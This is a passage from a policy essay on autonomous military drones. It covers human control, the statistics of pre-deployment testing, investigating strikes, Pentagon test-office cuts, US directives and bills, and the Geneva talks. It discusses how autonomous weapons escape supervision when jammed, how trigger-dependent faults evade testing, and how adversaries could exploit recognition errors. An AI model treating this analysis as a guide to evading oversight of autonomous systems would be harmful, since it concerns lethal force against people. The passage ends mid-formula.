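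Tracking can also guide design. Engineers can test whether a drone still recognises the same tank when the background changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers can improve control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. Their example is giving a separate lane to a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. The military equivalent is keeping a drone with crude recognition software away from places where it could encounter a school bus.

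None of this determines whether the limit should be 30 minutes or three hours. An army that expects heavy jamming and a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons will choose different numbers, and no definition will make them agree. The objection is therefore right about the phrase on its own but wrong about the more detailed accounts. It applies equally to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36 itself listed "appropriate" among several words that could replace "meaningful".

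### Is human judgment reliable enough to insist on?

Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives accurately and reasons well, when real soldiers often do neither.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), published by West Point's Modern War Institute, gives a first-hand account of such a failure. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

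Ramos still thinks it would be a mistake to let machines make such decisions in close ground combat. He argues that AI compares patterns and produces probabilities but doesn't understand what it sees. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which.

The episode is weak evidence for that conclusion. Experienced people with good equipment made the wrong judgment, and nothing in the account shows that software would have done worse. Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, which supports using software as an adviser. The account is better evidence for the value of tracing, because one person understood the weapons, had the authority to use them and took responsibility at once. A commander who launched an autonomous weapon could also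 take responsibility, but only with an equally good understanding of what it would do.

Bo offers better replies to Heller, rejecting the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons as flawed and disputing the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability. The comparison is misleading partly because people still write the target list, choose the area and decide to launch when a weapon is autonomous. A tired officer can make a mistake at any of these points, and the software can then add its own.

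A human reviewer also doesn't have to be better than the software to be useful. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of the mistakes reduces the wrong attacks from ten to three, even if they would do much worse than the software at finding all 1,000 targets alone. The reviewer helps by noticing mistakes the software misses. But they will also reject some correct targets, and those targets may go on to kill friendly troops. Review stops helping if the same thing misleads both the reviewer and the software. Ramos had several reports that agreed, but their agreement offered little protection if they shared a source of error.

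The objection therefore defeats the claim that a human decision guarantees a good one, but not the case for keeping a human check where it adds something. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. This distinction depends on the surroundings rather than the type of drone, so the same CCA might work autonomously when hunting bombers far out at sea but not when carrying bombs over a town.

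## Testing before use and investigation after a strike

Anyone who judges a drone by its results, or who relies on limits set at launch, needs to know how often it attacks the wrong target. Militaries can estimate this by testing the drone before use and investigating its strikes afterwards. The drone's class matters a great deal for both, because a one-way drone may destroy itself in every test and usually destroys its own records when it strikes.

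### How many tests a low error rate takes

If a drone attacks the wrong target with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When a test produces no errors, statisticians usually set a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate at the value of p that would make that result only 5 percent likely, and treat higher rates as implausible. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

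Showing that fewer than 1 strike in 1,000 goes wrong therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. If each trial destroys a $100,000 drone, the drones alone cost $300 million. The table repeats the calculation for a $35,000 drone such as LUCAS and for one at the House's proposed $3 million cap for expendable aircraft. The bottom row uses the error rate at which an attack by 250 drones would have a 1 percent chance of at least one unintended engagement.

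| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials | $35,000 drone | $100,000 drone | $3 million drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $10.5 million | $30 million | $900 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $105 million | $300 million | $9 billion |
| 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 | $2.6 billion | $7.5 billion | $225 billion |

A single error raises the number of trials required in the middle row from 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a drone with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the standard, would have about a 26 percent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials.

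Small tests prove very little by this measure. The Ukrainian defence ministry's range test allowed each company up to three attempts. Even a drone that hit the vehicle all three times could plausibly miss 63 percent of the time.

The number of trials needed to test a design to a given standard doesn't depend on how many drones the military buys, so destructive testing is easier to afford on large orders. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition it held in 2026, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). If they were all one design, 3,000 test drones would add 5 percent to the order, but testing ten designs to the same standard would take 30,000 drones and add 50 percent.

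All of this assumes that the trials resemble real strikes. Three thousand attacks on a tank in an empty field would reveal almost nothing about what the drone does when a bus drives past. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI-controlled robots, argues that ordinary sampling alone can't establish how often rare failures happen. It recommends concentrating simulations on the limits of what a machine can handle, then checking the results on real robots.

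Testers need far fewer trials if they stage dangerous situations on purpose. Suppose a bus comes into view in 1 strike in 100, and the drone makes mistakes only when it does. If testers put a bus in every trial, 300 trials without an error would put an upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate near buses, and so 1 in 10,000 on the overall rate. With randomly chosen conditions, testers would need 30,000 error-free trials to establish the same overall limit. But staging works only for dangers that testers have thought of, and only if they know roughly how often each one occurs.

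### Cheaper ways to test

An aircraft that lands after a test can fly the next one, but it wears out. The Air Force's scheme allowed an attritable aircraft up to 100 flights, so 3,000 test flights would use up at least 30 of them. At $20 million each, that would cost $600 million, twice as much as using 3,000 one-way drones at $100,000 each. Testers can reduce the cost by staging several mock attacks per flight. Ten per flight would use up three aircraft, worth $60 million, but the ten attacks would share the same weather, light and camera, so they would provide less evidence than ten separate flights. An exquisite aircraft lasts longer, but every test flight takes a scarce aircraft away from other work.

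Removing the warhead makes a test safer, but the drone is still lost when it crashes into the target. To save the drone, testers can program it to break off just before impact and land, or mount its camera and software on another aircraft. Both methods can show which target the software chose, but neither covers the last moments of an attack. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly failed to get around a building near its target, and a test that ended early could miss a fault like that. A test without a warhead also can't show whether the fuse works or how far the fragments fly, both of which affect the risk to people nearby.

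Simulation is the cheapest method by far. A million simulated attacks without an error would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3 in a million, but only in the simulation. The drone may do much worse in real smoke if it is thicker than the simulated smoke.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, accepts that simulation is necessary because live tests can't cover every combat scenario, but in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) it insists on repeatedly checking simulations against physical tests. Good models of enemy weapons are scarce. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes, for example, had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. For autonomous systems, DOT&E wants the Pentagon to invest in a credible "synthetic range", where testers could run a drone's real hardware and software in simulated surroundings.

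A sensible test program would combine the methods, using simulation to find the conditions in which a drone fails, mock attacks to check those findings, and a limited number of live shots to cover the final seconds. This might take hundreds of drones instead of thousands. But the claim that the drone is safe would then depend on an argument about how the results from the different methods combine, and testers could miss a mistake in that argument even if every test went well.

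### Why old results go out of date

Test results apply to the software version tested. If an army changed its drones' target-recognition program every month and ran 3,000 trials on each version, it would use 36,000 drones a year. At $100,000 each, the drones would cost $3.6 billion.

Frequent software updates are useful because the enemy keeps changing its jamming and decoys. The Department of Defense wants testers to confirm that AI weapons can be reprogrammed quickly and that changes haven't weakened critical safety features. These aims conflict when the safety checks take months.

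Waiting for test results can also do harm. Suppose the current version attacks the wrong target in 2 percent of strikes and an update would halve that. An army that carries out 1,000 strikes a month would make ten extra wrong attacks for every month it spent retesting. But the developers may be wrong about the improvement, which is the reason for testing it.

The amount of retesting should therefore depend on what changed. A new radio frequency probably needs less retesting than a new recognition program, but even a small change to the camera's software can alter the images the recognition program receives.

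Developers can do some of this work without flying a drone, by running the old and new versions on the same recorded footage. If the two versions select different targets in only 40 of 10,000 recordings, people can examine those 40 closely. This comparison misses any mistake that both versions make. It also can't show what the camera would have recorded if the new version had flown the drone along a different path.

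Test results can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists declining accuracy over time among the risks that testing before deployment doesn't remove. A drone trained on summer images may be less accurate in snow, or after the enemy repaints its lorries.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, one of which is that test evidence stays current. The AI agents it studies, which help to run military operations, keep a memory of earlier work, so their behaviour can change without an update. Outdated test evidence is therefore a more serious problem for software that directs a whole fleet than for a fixed recognition program on one drone.

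Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but that mature methods can still support narrower ones. Where testers can't produce evidence, they suggest setting conditions under which approval expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a drone, approval might expire when the recognition program changes, when winter starts or when the enemy introduces a new decoy. This would take little effort and would stop officers from relying on a two-year-old test just because nobody had withdrawn the approval.

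### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. On average there will be one wrong attack. The chance of none is about 37 percent, and the chance of more than five is about 1 in 1,700.

Suppose instead that the latest update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that sends every drone to the wrong target. The average is still one wrong attack, but 999 times out of 1,000 there will be none, and the other time all 1,000 drones will attack the wrong target.

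The first trial would reveal a fault that appeared on every flight. Faults that need a trigger, such as snow, a certain date or an unusual jamming signal, are more dangerous because even three thousand trials will miss them if the trigger is never present.

Shared conditions also make a test less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

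Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number in each group that shares the same conditions, and r measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If testers fly 100 trials a day for 30 days and r is 0.1, their 3,000 trials are equivalent to only about 275 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate is then roughly 1 in 90, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent trials would give. Spreading the trials over more days, places and seasons would help more than adding trials on the same days.

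An enemy can also trigger a fault on purpose. If its soldiers discover that a certain paint pattern makes a drone mistake a shed for a tank, they can paint every shed in the area. An error rate measured in random trials is therefore a poor guide to how often the drone will fail against an enemy who searches for its faults.

Using several kinds of drone limits the damage from any one fault. Ukraine has around 400 types, according to CSIS, so a fault in one type's onboard software would probably leave most of the others unaffected. But each type would need its own tests, and running 3,000 trials on each would take 1.2 million drones.

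Software that directs many types of drone could bring back the shared fault. Bondar and Mande want the US military to build a common system that can integrate drones from any manufacturer. It could prevent confusion between units, but if it mislabelled a hospital as a headquarters, it could send drones from a dozen companies there. The system therefore needs stricter testing than any single drone.

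Releasing updates in stages takes little effort and can catch faults early. If a fault shows up on one flight in five, ten drones that each fly once have about an 89 percent chance of revealing it before the rest of the fleet gets the update. A single correction can then fix a shared fault in every drone.

### What investigators can recover

Investigators need to establish what people ordered, what the drone's sensors recorded and what its software did. The table shows which records usually survive.

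| Record | One-way drone | Aircraft that returns | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch order, search area and target list | Survives if staff save it | Survives if staff save it | No effect |
| Software version and settings | Survives if staff save a copy before launch | Staff can also read it from the aircraft | No effect |
| Transmitted video and flight data | Survives up to the last transmission | Survives up to the last transmission | Nothing arrives after the link fails |
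| Onboard recordings | Usually destroyed | Come home with the aircraft | The recordings survive, but jammed satellite navigation may make positions wrong |

Jamming hampers investigations of one-way drones the most. When a drone uses last-stage guidance, jamming tends to cut the video just as the software takes over. Investigators may know which lorry the operator chose but have no record of the final 18 seconds, when the drone switched to a bus.

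The cheapest remedy is to save more before launch, including a record of the exact software version on each drone. If investigators have that version and the drone's video, they can rerun the software on the video to see whether it picks the same target. If the army changes its software every week and nobody recorded which version was on the drone, investigators may test the wrong one and clear a faulty program. Without the video, they can only test the software on scenes the drone might have encountered.

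Designers can also collect more information about a strike before the drone is destroyed. A fibre-optic cable carries video until impact. A second drone can film the strike, or the attacking drone can transmit one still image when it locks on. None of these works every time, but even one image could show whether the drone had locked on to a bus.

Wreckage sometimes provides the missing evidence, but it often lands where only the other side can reach it. After the strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian specialists examined the remains of a Russian drone, while any launch orders and software records would have been in Russia. Each side then has only part of the evidence and a motive to present it selectively. Owners who fear losing secrets may also design the electronics to erase their data, which would hinder their own investigators as well as the enemy's.

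Attritable aircraft can bring full recordings home, but the ones that are lost are not a random sample. Suppose 100 aircraft fly, ten are lost, and recordings from the other 90 show two wrong attacks. If the lost aircraft made three more in the heavily defended area where they went down, the surviving recordings miss three of the five wrong attacks. The aircraft's missiles don't come back, so investigators may know which target the pilot approved but not what the missile's own radar followed at the end.

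A Reaper with a working link leaves the best records. Investigators of the 2021 Kabul strike could find the child in the footage because the drone had transmitted the video and someone had kept it. If a one-way drone had hit the same car after losing contact, they might have had only a launch order and a crater to examine. A stealthy exquisite drone that keeps radio silence gives investigators excellent recordings if it returns, but almost none if it is lost.

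An army can investigate a strike that went wrong only if someone notices the error. Suppose it makes 1,000 strikes, observes the results of 200 and finds that two hit the wrong target. If it counts the other 800 as successes, it will calculate an error rate of 0.2 percent. But if the 200 were typical, the real rate is about 1 percent, and about eight other strikes hit the wrong target without the army noticing.

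Armies that keep good records can use combat to improve on their test results. A force that launches 3,000 drones a month gets as many trials each month as the $300 million test would provide, and under real conditions. Bondar and Mande call for systematic analysis after missions, so that commanders learn where autonomous systems fail before giving them more freedom. Near misses are worth recording because they reveal faults before anyone is hurt. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require records of target-selection data and a central collection of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

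Combat data should supplement testing before use, not replace it, because a drone that hits a bus by mistake in a war may kill passengers.

### The Pentagon's capacity to test

In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. The evaluations covered weapons of every kind, and the proportions were similar over the previous nine years. One reason for the lower ratings was that the tested system sometimes differed from the one troops received. Frequent software updates are likely to make this problem worse. The report has a chapter on the Army's Launched Effects drones but none on the Air Force's CCAs, although DOT&E may still have been following them.

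The office has had far fewer people to do this work since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The air warfare team went from 14 to four and then back up to six. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a higher starting total of 126 posts.

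The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because the office merged some entries. Even so, staff told GAO that they had received extra programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

Funding for testing may also fall. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), requests $112.4 million for operational testing in fiscal 2027, two-thirds less than the $336.1 million Congress provided for 2026. Lawmakers may well reject the cut, since the 2026 figure was about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ArcaMax. In mid-November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting the defence spending bill for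 2027.

Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. His argument has some merit for cheap drones, because a long evaluation at the end of development is of limited use if the software has changed several times before anyone reads it. GAO also criticized slow, old-fashioned testing. In December 2025 it found that Pentagon policies didn't fully reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The staff cuts make that reform harder to carry out, because early and repeated testing takes people.

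The gap is widest for weapons that the Pentagon develops quickly. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. GAO reported that DOT&E staff worried the services could use this route to avoid some tests, but it did not report this as an established practice.

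Outsiders can no longer easily check whether DOT&E found a drone's testing adequate, either. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to restore them, but until that happens, the public will have to find copies elsewhere.

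## National and international rules, and whether they should differ by class

American rules on autonomous weapons depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not on the drone's price or its chance of returning. The main proposals of 2026 for new rules wouldn't change that. It is fair to ask whether the rules should differ by class, since a drone's class affects how many a military can launch and how much evidence survives a mistake.

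### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires approval from three senior officials for most autonomous weapons, both before formal development begins and before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

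Before development, the reviewers verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment and that the way the weapon chooses targets accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. They also verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get more input from its operator, so a weapon that has lost its link has to stop. Before fielding, the reviewers want evidence that the tests and the legal review are complete, that crews are properly trained, and that engineers can reprogram the software quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

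Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by firing only at equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would probably include many jammers.

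These weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the department's purchasing rules are supposed to require a written record of why each one qualified for an exemption.

Each of the three loss-based classes includes some drones that need senior review and some that don't. The table's examples apply the directive's wording to drones like those described earlier and are not Pentagon decisions.

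| Class | No senior review | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Expendable | A one-way drone that can only home in on a lorry its operator picked | A one-way drone that can search an area for lorries |
| Attritable | A CCA that can fire only at a track its pilot approved | A CCA with a mode for finding new targets after its link fails |
| Exquisite | A Reaper whose crew chooses every target | A stealthy drone that hunts mobile missile launchers under radio silence |

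The CCA with the extra mode would need the review even if commanders did not plan to use that mode in most missions, because the directive covers weapons that have both kinds of mode. A drone like the Altius is harder to classify. It can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but its users intend an operator to approve each target, and it might avoid the review because the exemption depends on intention. The directive partly closes this gap by requiring commanders to get approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption.

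Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially enough to fall outside the original approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which matters especially for a drone whose software changes every few weeks. The list doesn't include the number of drones, so approval for a one-way drone that searches for radars covers ten of them or ten thousand, unless the larger attack counts as a new kind of mission.

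The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such waivers when it revised the policy. Congress has since addressed notification of waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which at least makes it harder for officials to skip the review without anyone outside the department knowing.

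The public can't tell how well the process works. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so an outsider can't easily find out whether a given drone passed the review, received a waiver or never needed a review because it was classified as semi-autonomous.

### Does price matter anywhere in the directive?

The directive sets no price limits and doesn't mention loss tolerance or any of the three classes. Some of its requirements do depend on how much harm a weapon could do. For example, testing must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A CCA carrying several missiles might need stronger evidence than a quadcopter carrying a grenade because the missiles could do more harm, not because the airframe costs more.

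Loss tolerance may still affect who uses the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The exemption applies equally to a $500 quadcopter and a $100 million stealth drone, but automatic self-defence is more tempting for an aircraft that its owner can't replace. A Reaper that returned fire automatically might qualify if an operator supervised the system and it fired only at equipment. A missile launcher counts as equipment, but firing at one could also hit its crew, who are usually nearby.

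Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the exemption had similarly made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog. He also doubted that one simple rule could cover the risks of a submarine-hunting drone, a huge swarm and a robot dog with a gun. That supports looking at what each weapon does, which the three classes don't describe.

### The overdue rewrite

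On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new text appears to have become public by early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so parts of the wider policy may never become public.

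The memorandum orders the Pentagon and other national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, but also to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. These aims may conflict. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct them when necessary. A strict reading would be demanding for drones, because nobody can monitor or correct a one-way drone that has lost its link. The Pentagon could read the definition more loosely and treat a drone as controllable if a commander can watch the results of one attack and change the settings for the next.

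A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. His concern about testing seems well founded, because the Pentagon's operational test office had lost much of its staff a year earlier.

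Others want a revision but disagree about how extensive it should be. Just Security argued that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, while CSIS wanted to extend them to the software that directs drones. Neither proposal would make price a test. A shortcut for cheap drones might still tempt officials who want to buy tens of thousands of them, but it would be a mistake if it covered drones that choose their own targets.

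The memorandum also bears on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. The memorandum now tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

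The government's concern is reasonable, because a supplier that withdrew its software during an operation could put soldiers at risk. But Anthropic's terms would have set a limit on function that the directive lacks, since the directive permits fully autonomous weapons once the reviewers approve them.

### What the Senate committee proposed

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would write much of the directive into law, so an administration could no longer change those parts without Congress. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely followed a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not an attempt to stop autonomous weapons.

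The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to explain what it requires:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and the weapon must send them enough data to do so.
- There must be a way to intervene in an attack or end it, and a fail-safe that enables manual control.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.
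- A central repository must collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also codify the senior review and prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would apply equally to every class, but some drones would find them much harder to meet. A Reaper with a working link already allows supervision and manual control. A CCA can bring home a record of how its software handled a target. A one-way drone in heavy jamming can do neither, so how the rules affect it would depend on how strictly officials read them. If a fail-safe has to work throughout the attack, the Harpy's autonomous mode would probably be unlawful for American forces wherever an enemy could jam the link. If the drone only needs to have a fail-safe at takeoff, that fail-safe may no longer work when someone needs to use it.

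The requirement to keep records is easier to apply. Saving a one-way drone's software and target list before launch would meet part of this requirement at almost no cost. A sensible regulation would also state what data the drone must transmit while it still has a link.

It isn't clear whether the framework survived negotiations with the House. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) comes with a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that the two chambers have agreed on a compromise. Its parts on procurement and on research and testing contain no section devoted to the framework. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped it, because the framework could be in a later part of the act, where Congress often puts general policy and where it put last year's section on waivers.

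Two other sections of the new bill concern problems described earlier. Section 212 deals with the availability of the test office's annual reports, which had disappeared from its public website. Section 146 would limit cuts to the Reaper fleet. This is an unusual case of Congress legislating about the loss of particular drones, but the section wouldn't regulate how Reapers choose targets.

Any rules Congress adopts will soon apply to a new buyer and user of drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which gives lawmakers a chance to attach conditions. Congress may not have much time to do so, because the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers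 if legislation didn't arrive.

### The Geneva talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of governments and campaign groups want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. But the convention works by consensus, so a few powerful states can block what most others want.

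At a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The conference therefore could not authorise treaty negotiations. It gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding.

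Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions make sense, because states have agreed to write something down, but the countries with the most advanced weapons can still refuse to be bound by it.

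Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons, counted 98 states on its side. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, implies that all of them back a treaty, but Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, and a government willing to negotiate may still reject the result.

The drafts have so far based human control on what a weapon does. A working text that the group's chair circulated in 2025 described the weapons by their ability to select and engage targets, and did not classify them by how acceptable their loss would be. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' "control". Negotiators may change the wording many times before 2028. Agreement on the phrase would leave the main dispute unresolved,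 because "context-appropriate" could allow either approval of each strike or a decision at launch.

China's stated position falls between the two camps. In a 2018 working paper, it described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the attack, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban on weapons that met all five conditions would prohibit very little, so China could support one and still build most of the drones that worry the campaigners. The Harpy, for instance, does not learn during its flight, and a CCA with an abort button can be stopped.

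Ukraine's interests conflict. Its defence ministry says that people still decide whether to strike, which is consistent with a rule requiring humans to select targets. But Russian jamming gives its forces a strong reason to let software choose targets, and a manufacturer's account of the test near Bakhmut suggests that this has already happened. Kyiv would take a large risk if it accepted strict limits that Moscow rejected. These considerations are not a formal negotiating position, but they show why a country that wants protection from Russian drones might hesitate to support a ban.

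### The case for class-based oversight

Supporters of class-based rules can argue that only cheap drones are likely to fly in the thousands, and that at that scale an error rate that does little harm across a dozen flights may cause many unintended engagements. An expendable drone is also harder to stop safely. A reusable aircraft is designed to return, so it can end a mission without attacking, but a one-way drone has to crash somewhere or destroy itself, and its records are usually lost with it.

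Class is also easier to inspect than function. Inspectors can check whether a drone has a built-in warhead and any means of landing, and the contract shows what the military paid. They can't see from outside whether the software will search for its own targets, and an update may change that overnight. Regulators in other fields often use rough measures that are easy to check for this reason, such as a drone's weight in American aviation rules.

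Choosing which drones get senior review by their class works better the more closely class tracks the dangerous feature, such as the ability to search for targets. Suppose a military has 100 drone designs, of which 60 are expendable and 25 can search for their own targets. Fifteen of the designs that can search are expendable. Sending every expendable design to senior review would take 60 reviews and catch 15 of the 25 that can search. Sending every design that can search would take 25 reviews and catch all of them, provided that developers described their drones honestly.

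If developers falsely described 40 percent of the drones that search for targets as semi-autonomous, the second rule would also catch only 15, but it would require 15 reviews instead of 60. These numbers are invented, but they show that supporters of class-based review would have to demonstrate either that developers very often hide what their drones do or that nearly all the drones that search for targets are in one class. The secrecy around the Pentagon's reviews makes the first claim hard to check, and the systems described earlier give little support for the second.

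### The case against it

The classes are too vague to carry legal consequences, since people have used "attritable" for aircraft whose prices differ by a factor of about 500. A treaty would have an even worse problem, because an aircraft's class depends partly on its owner's budget and fleet, and two armies could therefore have different duties when using identical weapons.

Makers could also relabel their drones by adding a parachute to a one-way drone and calling it reusable, or by leaving the sensors out of the quoted price. Replacing the labels with a price limit would stop some of this but could discourage safety features. Suppose stricter rules began at $10 million, the House committee's proposed cap for attritable aircraft. The maker of a $9.8 million drone might leave out a $300,000 backup radio that would let a pilot cancel more attacks, to stay under the limit. If the stricter rules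 applied to cheaper drones instead, the maker could escape them by charging more.

Someone killed by mistake loses just as much whether the drone cost $35,000 or $35 million, and the law of war doesn't excuse an attacker for using a cheap weapon, so expendable drones shouldn't be held to a lower standard of care. Safeguards can still differ, because different drones may need different equipment to meet the same standard. An aircraft that returns can bring its evidence back, while a one-way drone may have to send a photograph before it hits.

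The argument from equal harm also leaves open what should be equal. If every strike may have the same chance of error, an army that makes 250 strikes will expect far more mistakes than one that makes eight. A government could instead limit the expected number of unintended engagements in a whole operation. If that limit is E and the number of strikes is N, the error rate can be no higher than

p = E/N

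With a limit of 0.1 expected errors per operation, an operation of 250 strikes would need an error rate of 1 in 2,500 or better, which would take about 7,500 trials without an error to show. An operation of eight strikes would be allowed an error rate of 1 in 80. That is far too lax for people living near those eight targets, so the government would also need a maximum error rate for each strike, perhaps 1 in 1,000. That maximum would determine the required error rate for operations of up to 100 strikes, and the limit on the total would determine it for larger ones.

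This gives supporters of class-based rules the limit on numbers they want, without mentioning class. Eight one-way drones would face the same requirement as a Reaper firing eight missiles. Commanders could try to avoid the limit by labeling one large operation as ten small ones, so the count would have to cover a fixed period, such as a week.

### Limits on what a drone may do

Rules based on function control the attack directly. The ICRC's proposal already limits targets, area, time and the number of engagements, and the US directive covers time and area. The table shows how an officer might write such limits into an order for drones that search for targets.

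| Limit | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Armoured vehicles only | The software mistakes a tractor for a tank |
| Area | A square 3 km on each side | Jammed navigation puts the drone outside the square |
| Time | 20 minutes of searching | Civilians arrive within the 20 minutes |
| Number launched | 12 drones | The commander launches another 12 |

A simple model shows how the limits work together. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, at a rate of λ per square kilometre per hour. If the area is A, the search lasts t hours and the software wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle with probability e, the expected number of wrong attacks is about

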